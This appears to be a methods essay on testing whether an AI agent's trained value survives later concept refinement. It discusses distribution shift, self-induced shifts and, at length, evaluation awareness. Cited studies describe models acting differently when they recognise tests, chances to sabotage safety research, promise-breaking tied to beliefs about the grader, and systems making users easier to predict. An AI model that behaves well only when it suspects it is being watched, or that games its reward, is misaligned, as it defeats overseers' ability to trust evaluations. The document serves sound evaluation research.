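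Group A's answers kept their order within their own half, which suggests how researchers might look for a hidden value. They could give the agent a choice between two equally fast routes, only one of which passes through a shoal of cod. A general push towards speed would favour neither route. If the agent consistently takes the route without cod, some of its value has survived and still affects what it does, even if it hits cod whenever a detour would take longer. A control agent without value training should choose between the two routes roughly at random.

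## Did the test cases change instead of the value?

An agent can injure more fish after concept refinement even if training has not changed how it treats them, because the later test may contain harder cases. Suppose it injures fish in 5% of clear-water cases and 25% of murky ones, where it sees them late. If the first test is 90% clear water and 10% murky, the agent injures fish in 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%, of cases overall. If the second test is half clear and half murky, the same agent injures fish in 15% of cases.

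### Two checkpoints and two sets of cases

To tell whether a change in error rate comes from the agent or the test cases, researchers can run the checkpoints from before and after refinement on both the old and the new cases. The table gives invented error rates for two possible outcomes. Every case involves fish that the lesson doesn't reclassify, so the disagreement over whether the value covers whales doesn't affect the scores.

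| Agent | Old cases (90% clear, 10% murky) | New cases (50% clear, 50% murky) |
|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 7% | 15% |
| After refinement, if nothing has changed | 7% | 15% |
| After refinement, if it now errs in 45% of murky cases | 9% | 25% |

Researchers who test the early agent only on the old cases and the later agent only on the new ones will see a rise from 7% to 15%, or from 7% to 25%. They can't tell how much of either rise comes from training. They are usually missing the early agent's score on the new cases, which they can get only if they saved its checkpoint.

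Even with all four results, the size of the training effect depends on which cases are tested. For the agent in the last row, training added 2 percentage points of error on the old cases and 10 on the new ones. Both figures are correct, and they differ because training added errors only in murky water, which is rare in the old test. With only 100 old cases, 10 of them murky, researchers would expect about two extra errors and could easily miss the problem. Reporting results for clear and murky water separately avoids this, as long as the test has enough cases of each.

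Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made a comparison of this kind with commercial models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed the model's last response and had a newer model write a replacement. They used the results to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release. To find out how much the choice of conversations mattered, they gave GPT-5.4 one set from users of GPT-5.2 and another from its own users. The model and the simulation were the same both times, so any difference in the results came from the conversations.

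They also simulated GPT-5.4's responses to its own users' conversations and compared those responses with its real behaviour after release. This isolated a third possible cause, the test environment, which mattered more than the conversations for the largest errors. For example, they had predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the real figure was 35.2. With a perfect simulation, their worst remaining prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Errors from the environment and errors from the conversations sometimes partly cancelled out, so an accurate overall prediction did not prove that either was small.

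The simulated sea could cause the same problem if the researchers update its software between tests. Running one checkpoint on identical cases in both versions would show whether the update had this effect.

### Comparing results on shared cases

Sometimes researchers cannot rerun the early agent and have only a record of the cases it met and what it did. They could adapt a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method starts with one fixed model that performs differently on two sets of data, P and Q, and constructs a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both.

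If R_P(x) is the model's average error on input x in the first data set, R_Q(x) is the same for the second, and E means an average over the inputs in a distribution, then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The bracketed terms at either end measure the effect of changing which inputs occur. The middle term measures how much the error has changed on fixed inputs. The sum is exact because the intermediate quantities cancel.

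In one of their tests, a model used census data to predict whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The middle term accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the drop and the other two for about 2 together. So the drop came mainly from people with the same recorded characteristics having different chances of being employed in the two states, rather than from Maryland having more people whose employment was hard to predict. The chances differed because the experimenters had deliberately left out education. When they added it and trained a new model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

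To use the sum in a value-retention experiment, researchers would replace P with the early agent on the old cases and Q with the later agent on the new ones. This adapts the method, since Cai and colleagues keep the model fixed and change only the data. The middle term would then estimate how much training changed the agent's results on cases that both tests contain.

Cai and colleagues give each input a weight in S proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its frequencies in the two data sets. For the old and new mixes of water, this gives a shared mix of about 79% clear and 21% murky. The early agent would err on 9.1% of that mix, and the later agent, which errs in 45% of murky cases, on 13.2%. The rise from 7% to 25% then breaks down as follows:

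| Step | Change in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Early agent, from the old mix to the shared mix | +2.1 |
| Early agent to later agent, on the shared mix | +4.1 |
| Later agent, from the shared mix to the new mix | +11.8 |
| Total | +18.0 |

The 4.1 points fall between the four-way comparison's 2 points for the old cases and 10 for the new ones. The figure depends on the shared mix, so researchers should report which mix they used.

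Real cases differ in more than water clarity, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which set each input came from, and give more weight to inputs from each set that resemble those in the other. But the classifier can use only recorded features. If the fish in the new test swim faster and nobody recorded their speed, the middle term will wrongly attribute the extra injuries to training. The four-way comparison is therefore safer when both checkpoints are available.

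Averages can also hide a serious change in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. The user chooses both thresholds in advance. In the simulated sea, such a test might find that the agent now hits far more juvenile cod in murky water while its average barely changes.

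### When the two sets do not overlap

If the old test had instead contained no murky water, the shared mix would contain only clear water, where both agents err 5% of the time, so the middle term would be zero. The whole rise from 5% to 25% would appear in the last term, as an effect of the new cases. In the invented example, half of the rise is really due to training, because the early agent would have averaged only 15% on the new cases, but nobody could learn this from the old test's records.

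If the old and new cases don't overlap, there is no shared mix on which to compare the agents. For example, if the old cases were all in open water and the new ones are all under ice, every product p(x)q(x) is zero. Suppose the early agent erred on 5% of the old cases and the later agent errs on 30% of the new ones. The new cases explain the whole difference if the early agent would also have erred on 30% of them, whereas training explains it if the early agent would have erred on 5%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition isn't valid when there is no overlap.

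Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a general form of the problem. The set of inputs that a distribution covers is its support. Data from one distribution do not determine how outcomes depend on inputs outside its support, so an average that includes such inputs can take arbitrary values. (The "concept shift" in their title means a change in the outcomes that go with given inputs, which is unrelated to concept refinement.)

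They compare neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. To pair inputs from the two sets, they use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement of its points. The amount of movement measures how far the inputs have shifted, and the difference in outcomes within pairs measures the shift in how outcomes depend on inputs. A small penalty makes the pairing unique, so the result is well defined even when the sets share no inputs.

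However, this depends on a measure of distance, and concept refinement can make nearby cases differ in the respect that matters. A whale and a whale shark are similar in size and shape, so the method might well pair them, but after the lesson the agent counts only the whale shark as a fish. Chen and Xia also use their measures to put an upper limit on a model's error in the new setting. This limit requires that the model's output not change too abruptly between similar inputs, and an agent that has learned a sharp boundary between fish and mammals may not meet that condition. Even if the limit holds, it applies only to the later agent's error and does not show what the early agent would have done.

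A saved checkpoint solves the problem for most cases, because researchers can test the early agent under the ice too. It helps less with cases that rely on the new concept. If the new test includes the typed command "report any mammals you pass", an agent that has never learned what a mammal is may fail for that reason alone.

### A value that the agent never learned

New cases can also show that value training taught something other than the intended value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by pairing values with surface features and then breaking the pairing.

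In each question, a language model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one set, the user always prefers an AI legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never adapts. The user could be choosing based on the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (adaptability). The model then predicts the user's choice between a tool that avoids harm but never adapts and one that adapts but puts correcting errors first. The generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

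Across nine models, the rate was 0.30, meaning the models followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Showing them more choices made almost no difference. The table gives the rates for four of the models and for all nine together, including versions in which the model reasoned before answering or was explicitly told to follow the deeper value.

| Model | Ordinary question | With reasoning | With explicit instruction |
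|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| All nine models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate also varied by value, from 0.51 for tradition to well below 0.30 for some others.

Following the surface feature isn't clearly a mistake, because the user's choices support both readings equally, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values don't always guide choices. But the models still scored below chance when the explicit instruction removed most of that ambiguity. They could accurately match options to values when told which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to be in inferring a value from a pattern of choices.

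The benchmark is indirect evidence about value training, because the models learned from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights, and predicted someone else's choices instead of acting on a value of their own. The pairing was also perfect, which Ashkinaze and colleagues call a worst case, and none of the models is newer than April 2025. Still, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned from rewards, so the problem is not limited to learning from prompts.

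Suppose every cod and herring in the simulated sea swam in a shoal during value training. The agent might have learned to avoid shoals. The lesson then teaches it that seahorses are fish, and the researchers add solitary seahorses to the test. The agent correctly calls them fish but hits them anyway. It may never have had a value about fish, even though the result looks like a value that failed to follow the refined concept.

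The researchers can check this by testing the checkpoint from before the lesson on a solitary cod. The agent classed cod as fish from the start, so refinement can't explain how it treats this one. If the early agent hits the solitary cod but avoids shoals, it never learned to spare fish in general, and the seahorse test only revealed this. If it spares the solitary cod, the researchers still have to explain the injured seahorses. They would do better to run this check before refinement begins, and to vary features like grouping during value training so that fish don't always appear in shoals.

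### New situations that refinement creates

So far, the researchers have chosen the cases. Outside a test, an agent's own behaviour partly determines which situations it meets, and a better concept can change that behaviour. For example, an agent that learns whales come up to breathe might start travelling deeper to avoid the delay of going round them. Deeper water is murkier, so the agent would meet more fish that it sees late.

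*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls a change in a system's inputs auto-induced if the system's own behaviour causes it. A crash-prediction system trained in summer will encounter snowy roads in winter whatever it does, so that shift is not auto-induced. But if it warns drivers and they avoid collisions, it has changed its own data. The literature on performative prediction studies the same effect. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which influence the roads people take.

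*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases that follows from deploying a model with parameters θ. If θ₀ is the agent before refinement, θ₁ is the agent afterwards, and L(θ, D) is the error rate of agent θ on cases D, then a test with fixed cases measures

L(θ₁, D(θ₀)) − L(θ₀, D(θ₀))

while the full effect of refinement is

L(θ₁, D(θ₁)) − L(θ₀, D(θ₀))

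Suppose the agent still errs in 5% of clear-water cases and 25% of murky ones, but its new routes change the mix from 90/10 to 50/50. Its error rate on the fixed test stays at 7%. With the new mix, its error rate rises from 7% to 15%, so the full effect is 8 percentage points. The agent has kept its value in the sense that it treats fish in any given situation exactly as it did before, but refinement has led it to injure more of them.

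To measure the full effect, researchers could let both checkpoints steer freely through copies of the same sea, record the situations each one reaches, and then start each checkpoint in the situations the other reached. This again compares two agents on two sets of cases, but here the agents produced the cases. Running both over the same period also controls for changes that neither agent caused. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that realistic shifts usually combine changes the model causes with changes it doesn't, such as seasons and policy changes.

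An agent may even increase its reward by changing its own inputs. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for predicting what users will click can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. In their simplest tests, systems trained in the ordinary way did not use the second option, but they often did when an outer process repeatedly copied the best-performing learners. If the agent in the underwater vehicle collected its own examples during concept refinement and was rewarded for classifying them correctly, it might similarly learn to stay where the animals are easy to identify. It would then start the retention test with navigation habits that the training was not intended to produce.

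Starting the agent in recorded situations is limited in long tasks because once it acts differently from the agent that produced the recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one response per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions. This result may not hold for an agent whose choice of route determines everything it encounters afterwards.

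The shift is also harder to anticipate when a model gains abilities that change how people use it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that deploying any model will shift its inputs, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do. Williams and colleagues got good predictions from past conversations across several GPT-5 releases, but they caution that this is not evidence the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities. The old conversations might contain no requests that need the new ability, and the early model might be unable to attempt such requests.

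## Does the model act differently because it recognises a test?

Two checkpoints can behave differently on identical cases because only one of them recognises the cases as a test. This evaluation awareness is an especially troublesome confound in a value-retention experiment because concept refinement, the training being studied, can produce it.

### How a better concept can give the test away

Suppose nobody programmed the whales in the simulated sea to surface for air. An agent that classes whales as fish finds nothing odd about this. After the lesson about mammals, it expects whales to surface, so the sea looks artificial. The lesson has corrected the agent's concept of fish and also made the test easier to recognise.

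The control copies that learned about the geology of the sea floor don't remove the problem, because they would not notice anything wrong with the whales. If the copies that learned about mammals steer differently from these controls, it could be because they recognised the test rather than because they have a better concept.

If the agent recognises a share r of the situations as tests, spares the fish in a share a of those and in a share b of the rest, then its score is

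ra + (1 − r)b

The table gives invented figures for situations with cod in the way, which the lesson doesn't reclassify.

| Agent | Recognised as tests | Spared when recognised | Spared otherwise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 10% | 95% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Afterwards, with the same value | 60% | 95% | 70% | 85% |
| Afterwards, with a weaker value | 60% | 95% | 55% | 79% |
| Afterwards, if it disregards simulated fish | 60% | 40% | 70% | 52% |

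The agent with the weaker value would injure more fish in a real sea than it did before the lesson, yet its score has risen. The agent in the last row treats fish outside tests as it did before, but its score has collapsed because it now realises that many of the fish in the test aren't real. Language models could plausibly produce either kind of misleading score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

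The score alone doesn't reveal r, a or b, so researchers need a separate measure of recognition.

### Waiting for a remark, or asking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures what it calls unprompted and prompted evaluation awareness (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

The unprompted measure counts how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or output, that it may be taking a test. A second model scans the transcripts for such remarks, and people review the ones it flags. The prompted measure shows whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked. In one version, the model sees two transcripts and picks the one more likely to be a test. In the other, the experimenters load a single transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, and ask whether it came from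 a test.

Souly and colleagues applied both to models acting as research assistants inside an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence because the institute had no access to that model's reasoning. Models that mentioned a test didn't necessarily act on the suspicion. Often they did the task anyway and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

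The rate also depends on which attempts the experimenters count. Souly and colleagues used a version of the auditing tool Petri that can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try again if the model becomes suspicious. They therefore report separate figures for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts. Researchers comparing checkpoints should do the same. If the later checkpoint voices suspicion more often, the tool will discard more of its attempts, and counting only the last ones could hide the difference.

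A model can recognise a test by its environment, such as unconvincing output from a simulated tool, or by the task itself. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues summarised tasks their own staff had given to the coding assistant Claude Code and ran the same tasks in simulation. Models could barely tell these simulations from the real sessions. The best model picked correctly in 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. (All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, so for other models the real and simulated transcripts also differed in which model had written them.) But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject.

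In the simulated sea, whales that never surface are a fault in the environment that the researchers can fix. The task itself is harder to disguise, because an agent may well notice that every short route runs through a shoal. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion does no harm if the same tasks are as common in real use, because the agent would be suspicious there too. That condition probably doesn't hold for most retention tests.

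### Do models recognise tests more often as they learn?

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, by asking closed questions about where each transcript came from. They report AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. Google's score, for instance, rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

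Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so this doesn't show that better concepts were the cause. Changes during the training of a single model are more relevant. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the test itself during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. That case resembles concept refinement more closely, because the training did not target the model's values.

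In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through four stages of training. They gave each checkpoint 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and sampled three outputs per prompt. A judge model scored each output from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for an output that the model changed because it thought someone was testing it. The table shows the share of outputs that scored above 0.

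| Training stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Stated awareness of being tested rose after supervised fine-tuning in both model sizes, and rose again after reasoning training in the larger model. The rise may be partly due to the models writing more, since the base models answered directly while the reasoning models wrote out their thoughts first and so had more opportunity to mention a test.

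A model can mention tests less often while getting better at recognising them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked after the interaction (45.5% versus 12.5%), but mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% versus 11.0%). A researcher who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

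Asking a model whether it is being tested has its own biases. Li and colleagues treat a model's answers as an upper limit on what it would notice unaided, assuming that it answers honestly and that the question doesn't raise the suspicion. The results also depend heavily on the wording. GPT-5.4 almost never recognised transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but usually did when asked about its origin. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of the set that worked best for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08.

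The source of the real transcripts accounted for another 11.25% of the variation in the scores, because models of every family rated transcripts written by Claude models as more realistic. This bias persisted when the experimenters replaced up to nine messages at the end of a transcript. OpenAI's simulated deployments regenerate only the final response, so they may retain some of this bias.

In a value-retention experiment, researchers should show every checkpoint the same transcripts and ask it a wide range of questions. A question that revealed the early model's suspicion that it was being tested may work badly after refinement, and the weaker result would then look like a fall in awareness.

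### What does a probe detect?

A probe avoids the problem of asking, because it reads the model's activations without adding anything to the prompt. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one describes a real user and the other an evaluator. If a(x) is the model's activation at the last token of prompt x, the probe is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt:

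v = (1/16) Σ [a(x_real) − a(x_test)]

The score of a new prompt is its activation's component along v. A low score means that the activation lies towards the test side.

They tested the probe on six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, using prompts from MASK and from real conversations. AUROC was above 0.7 at the probe's best layer in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. Across individual prompts, the two measures were only weakly correlated, with an absolute correlation of at most 0.19 at every layer, and in most models a random direction did about as well.

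One explanation is that models represent the difference between tests and real use but seldom mention it. Another is that the probe picks up something other than recognition. The measure of stated awareness is also uncertain, because it depends on the judge prompt. Heidari and colleagues scored the same outputs with a second judge prompt that didn't define awareness. In outputs from the Olmo models after supervised fine-tuning and later stages, the second judge found some awareness in 57% to 67%, compared with 3% to 6% for the first. They then read 80 outputs that the first judge had scored 0 and the second had scored high. Only 4 explicitly mentioned a test, and most of the others discussed the role or instructions the model had received. The first, stricter judge was evidently better, but a researcher with only the second would have reported widespread awareness.

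Tests often differ in format from ordinary requests, and a probe trained to recognise tests may detect only the format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from content in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The study used another model to rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. For test content in a casual format, it used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The standard probe learned only from actual benchmark questions and casual user requests, while the paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

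| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded almost entirely to layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had practically no effect on its output. Paired training removed most of the error, but it may not have isolated recognition of tests. The paired probe was tested on the same kinds of prompt it was trained on, and it could have learned to detect the dialogue benchmark or the style of the rewriting model. Devbunova describes some of her datasets as proxies, and her results cover only linear probes on one model.

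Heidari and colleagues' pairs are less prone to this error because the two prompts in each pair match in style and length. But MASK prompts differ from real conversations in topic and style, so separating them with an AUROC above 0.7 doesn't prove that the probe detects whether the model recognises a test.

The phrases used to announce a test or real use can also determine the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing real use, giving 36 probes for each model, and then correlated each probe's success with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. For one of the test phrases, changing only the description of real use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations, suggesting that larger models were more aware of tests, and negative for the other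 15. Two published studies report opposite trends, and Noël could reproduce both by changing the wording.

Only 0.8% of the variation in his scores came from stable differences between the models. Much more came from the models' different reactions to each wording, so adding test items hardly helps. Noël expresses this with a reliability coefficient:

reliability = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_r²/(kn))

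σ_m² is the variance between models, σ_mw² and σ_mi² measure how much the differences between models change with the wording and the test items, and σ_r² is the remaining variance. The number of wordings is k, and the number of item sets is n. With one wording and one item set, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited item sets would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.80.

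The main figures come from four small models. Two other model families gave trends of different sizes, but again some were positive and some negative. Noël's results concern the probes, and he doesn't deny that models represent tests. The results apply to comparisons between checkpoints if refinement changes how a model reacts to a particular wording. A researcher could then find more awareness after refinement with one probe and less with another. To guard against this, researchers can use many wordings, report the result for each, and include a probe whose test and real-use labels have been shuffled. In Noël's reanalysis of published results, probes with shuffled labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

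### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Nobody knows for certain when an ordinary model has recognised a test, so it is hard to check whether a probe is correct. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an attempt to create a known answer to check probes against. The researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to print a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it thought it was taking a test, while its written reasoning rarely mentioned tests. They then tried to predict the sign from the activations that preceded it.

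They tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. None consistently did better than chance.

This is strong evidence against relying on current probes to detect recognition in individual cases, particularly since the experimenters consider their setting easy. But the sign is an imperfect label for recognition. Without special instructions, the model printed it on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so it apparently recognised little besides exam questions. Training may also have linked the sign to certain kinds of question without making it a reliable indicator of whether the model recognises a test.

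### A test of what?

Researchers usually measure test awareness as a single number, but a model's reaction may depend on the apparent purpose of the test. For *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often triggered test awareness. A grading model sorted the responses by the content of Qwen's reasoning.

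| What the reasoning said | Share of responses in which the model refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 34.7% |
| Someone is testing what I can do | 42.6% |
| Someone is testing what I am willing to do | 79.8% |
| Both | 54.1% |
| Someone is testing me, with no purpose given | 77.2% |

Some of this difference could come from the requests, since a more dangerous request may make the model more likely both to suspect a safety test and to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore compared responses to the same requests. The model complied in 57.3% of responses where it suspected a capability test and in 25.2% where it suspected a safety test, a gap of 32 percentage points.

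The researchers also inserted short sentences about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one, then let the model continue. Results differed by up to about 22 points depending on the kind of sentence inserted, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. According to one passage, the capability sentences reduced compliance, and according to another, they reduced refusals. The correlation is therefore better evidence than the intervention, but it comes mainly from a single model and requests selected for high awareness.

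The agent in the underwater vehicle may take the short route through the cod if it suspects a speed trial, but go round them if it suspects that someone is counting injured fish. Concept refinement could switch it from the first suspicion to the second without changing how often it suspects a test. Two checkpoints that have the same value and suspect tests equally often might then score differently, so researchers should record which kind of test the model suspects as well as how often it suspects one.

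### What steering can and cannot establish

All of these measures are correlational. To test whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. In the simulated sea, they might steer both checkpoints towards "real use". If the later checkpoint then spares far fewer cod and the early one behaves as before, recognition may have been raising the later checkpoint's score.

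Heidari and colleagues steered four models along their probe directions. A push towards "test" increased stated awareness by about 0.2 points on the 0 to 3 scale in the larger Olmo model, 0.7 in the smaller one and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The direction can therefore influence what these models say about tests, but this doesn't show that it normally causes such remarks. They didn't measure whether steering changed honesty or any other value. A value-retention experiment would most need the push towards "real use", but this didn't consistently reduce stated awareness because the models rarely mentioned tests to begin with.

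Steering can also damage the model. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and Heidari and colleagues left these out of their averages. In a retention test, how researchers handle such failures could decide the result. An agent that stops moving would seem more careful because it injures no fish, while one that navigates clumsily would injure more fish and seem to have a weak value. The buoy task, which tests navigation without involving the value, can help detect clumsiness. Steering in a random direction at the same strength shows how much disruption alone changes the score.

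Steering may change more than recognition, even when it does no visible damage. Zhuang and Aranguri cite findings that the directions researchers use to suppress awareness overlap with those for a user's intentions, and that unrelated directions can work as well. In their experiment, steering Qwen3-32B towards awareness changed which kind of awareness it expressed. Among responses that mentioned a test, the share about capability alone rose from 28.9% to 57.0%, and the share about safety alone fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. They couldn't tell whether steering had changed how the model interpreted the test or which responses mentioned one.

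Researchers also disagree about how much recognition matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews evidence on both sides. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Researchers therefore can't correct their own retention score by subtracting an effect measured in another study.

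A simpler approach is to tell both checkpoints that they are taking a test. If both then recognise the test, a difference in their scores can't come from only one having recognised it, though the difference may not predict how either behaves in real use. The researchers would still have to check that both recognised it. When its instructions described the interaction as an evaluation, the model trained to print the section sign printed it on 94.3% of the HarmBench requests, but in only 0.4% of scenarios in which an AI agent had a chance to misbehave.

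## Which comparisons separate the explanations?

Each test described so far can rule out one or two explanations for the injured whales. Researchers can compare all the explanations in one experiment by copying a value-trained checkpoint, giving the copies different later training and running every test on all of them. The groups of copies are the arms of the experiment, as in a drug trial.

### The arms

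The table assumes an agent that can read. Every arm uses the same cases, including some with cod in the way, which the lesson doesn't affect, and some with whales in the way, which it does.

| Arm | What the copies get after value training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Documents explaining that whales are mammals | The arm under study |
| Sham | Equally many documents on the geology of the sea floor | Further training of any kind |
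| Prompt only | The lesson about whales as text in the prompt, with no training | Changes to the weights |
| Opposite lesson | Documents maintaining that whales are fish | Reading a great deal about whales |
| Irrelevant refinement | Documents explaining that kelp is an alga, not a plant | Learning to reclassify something |

The prompt-only arm leaves the weights unchanged, so if those copies stop sparing whales, neither forgetting nor a lost skill can be the reason. If they continue to spare whales, that is only weak evidence, because they may not believe what they read. Studies of Qwen3-32B differ on whether prompting or training has the larger effect. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, the model was told that "Qwen3" believes a certain false claim. It acted to a moderate extent as if harmless claims of this kind were true when it learned this from training documents,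 but not at all when the same information was in its prompt. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, an experiment on AI personhood, prompting had the larger effect. Sutradhar and Roger tried a compromise by training a model on documents with the matching facts in its prompt. This worked better than plain prompting, but the model still gave way when someone argued with it over several turns.

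The opposite lesson is useful because documents can change behaviour just by discussing a subject. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores outputs during training. The researchers trained two copies of a model on matched sets of documents, one set per copy. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then counted how often each copy broke an explicit promise to finish a coding task.

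A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if documents had taught it that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if they had taught it the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, both well below its rate before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent. A researcher who had trained only the first copy of the early checkpoint would have seen it break the promise less often than before, and might have concluded that the belief made it more honest. Comparing the two copies shows that the one with this belief broke the promise more often, by 16 percentage points.

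In the whale experiment, the opposite lesson is false, so the copies may believe it less firmly than the true one. Researchers should ask both arms the same questions about whales. They could also base the lessons on an invented animal, so that neither lesson contradicts what the agent already knows.

### Choosing the sham training

Researchers need the sham arm because training on documents can damage a model regardless of what the documents are about. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 5,000 invented news passages. Its score for following instructions fell from 80.7% to 65.8%, and its score on difficult mathematics from 49.9% to 24.5%. In most of the models they tested, the abilities that had improved most in post-training (the stages after general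 pretraining) also declined most. A newly trained value may be similarly easy to weaken.

Højmark and colleagues matched two sets of documents by giving them equal numbers of tokens and documents, and by keeping the document types, structure, tone and number of facts similar. They concede that some other difference between the sets could still favour one side.

The subject of the sham documents matters too. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training for helpfulness eroded the compassion for animals that the model had learned earlier and damaged its moral reasoning, while training on code left its moral reasoning intact. Researchers who used helpfulness examples as their sham could therefore damage the value in a way that the refinement doesn't. Subtracting that extra damage would lead them to underestimate the effect of the refinement.

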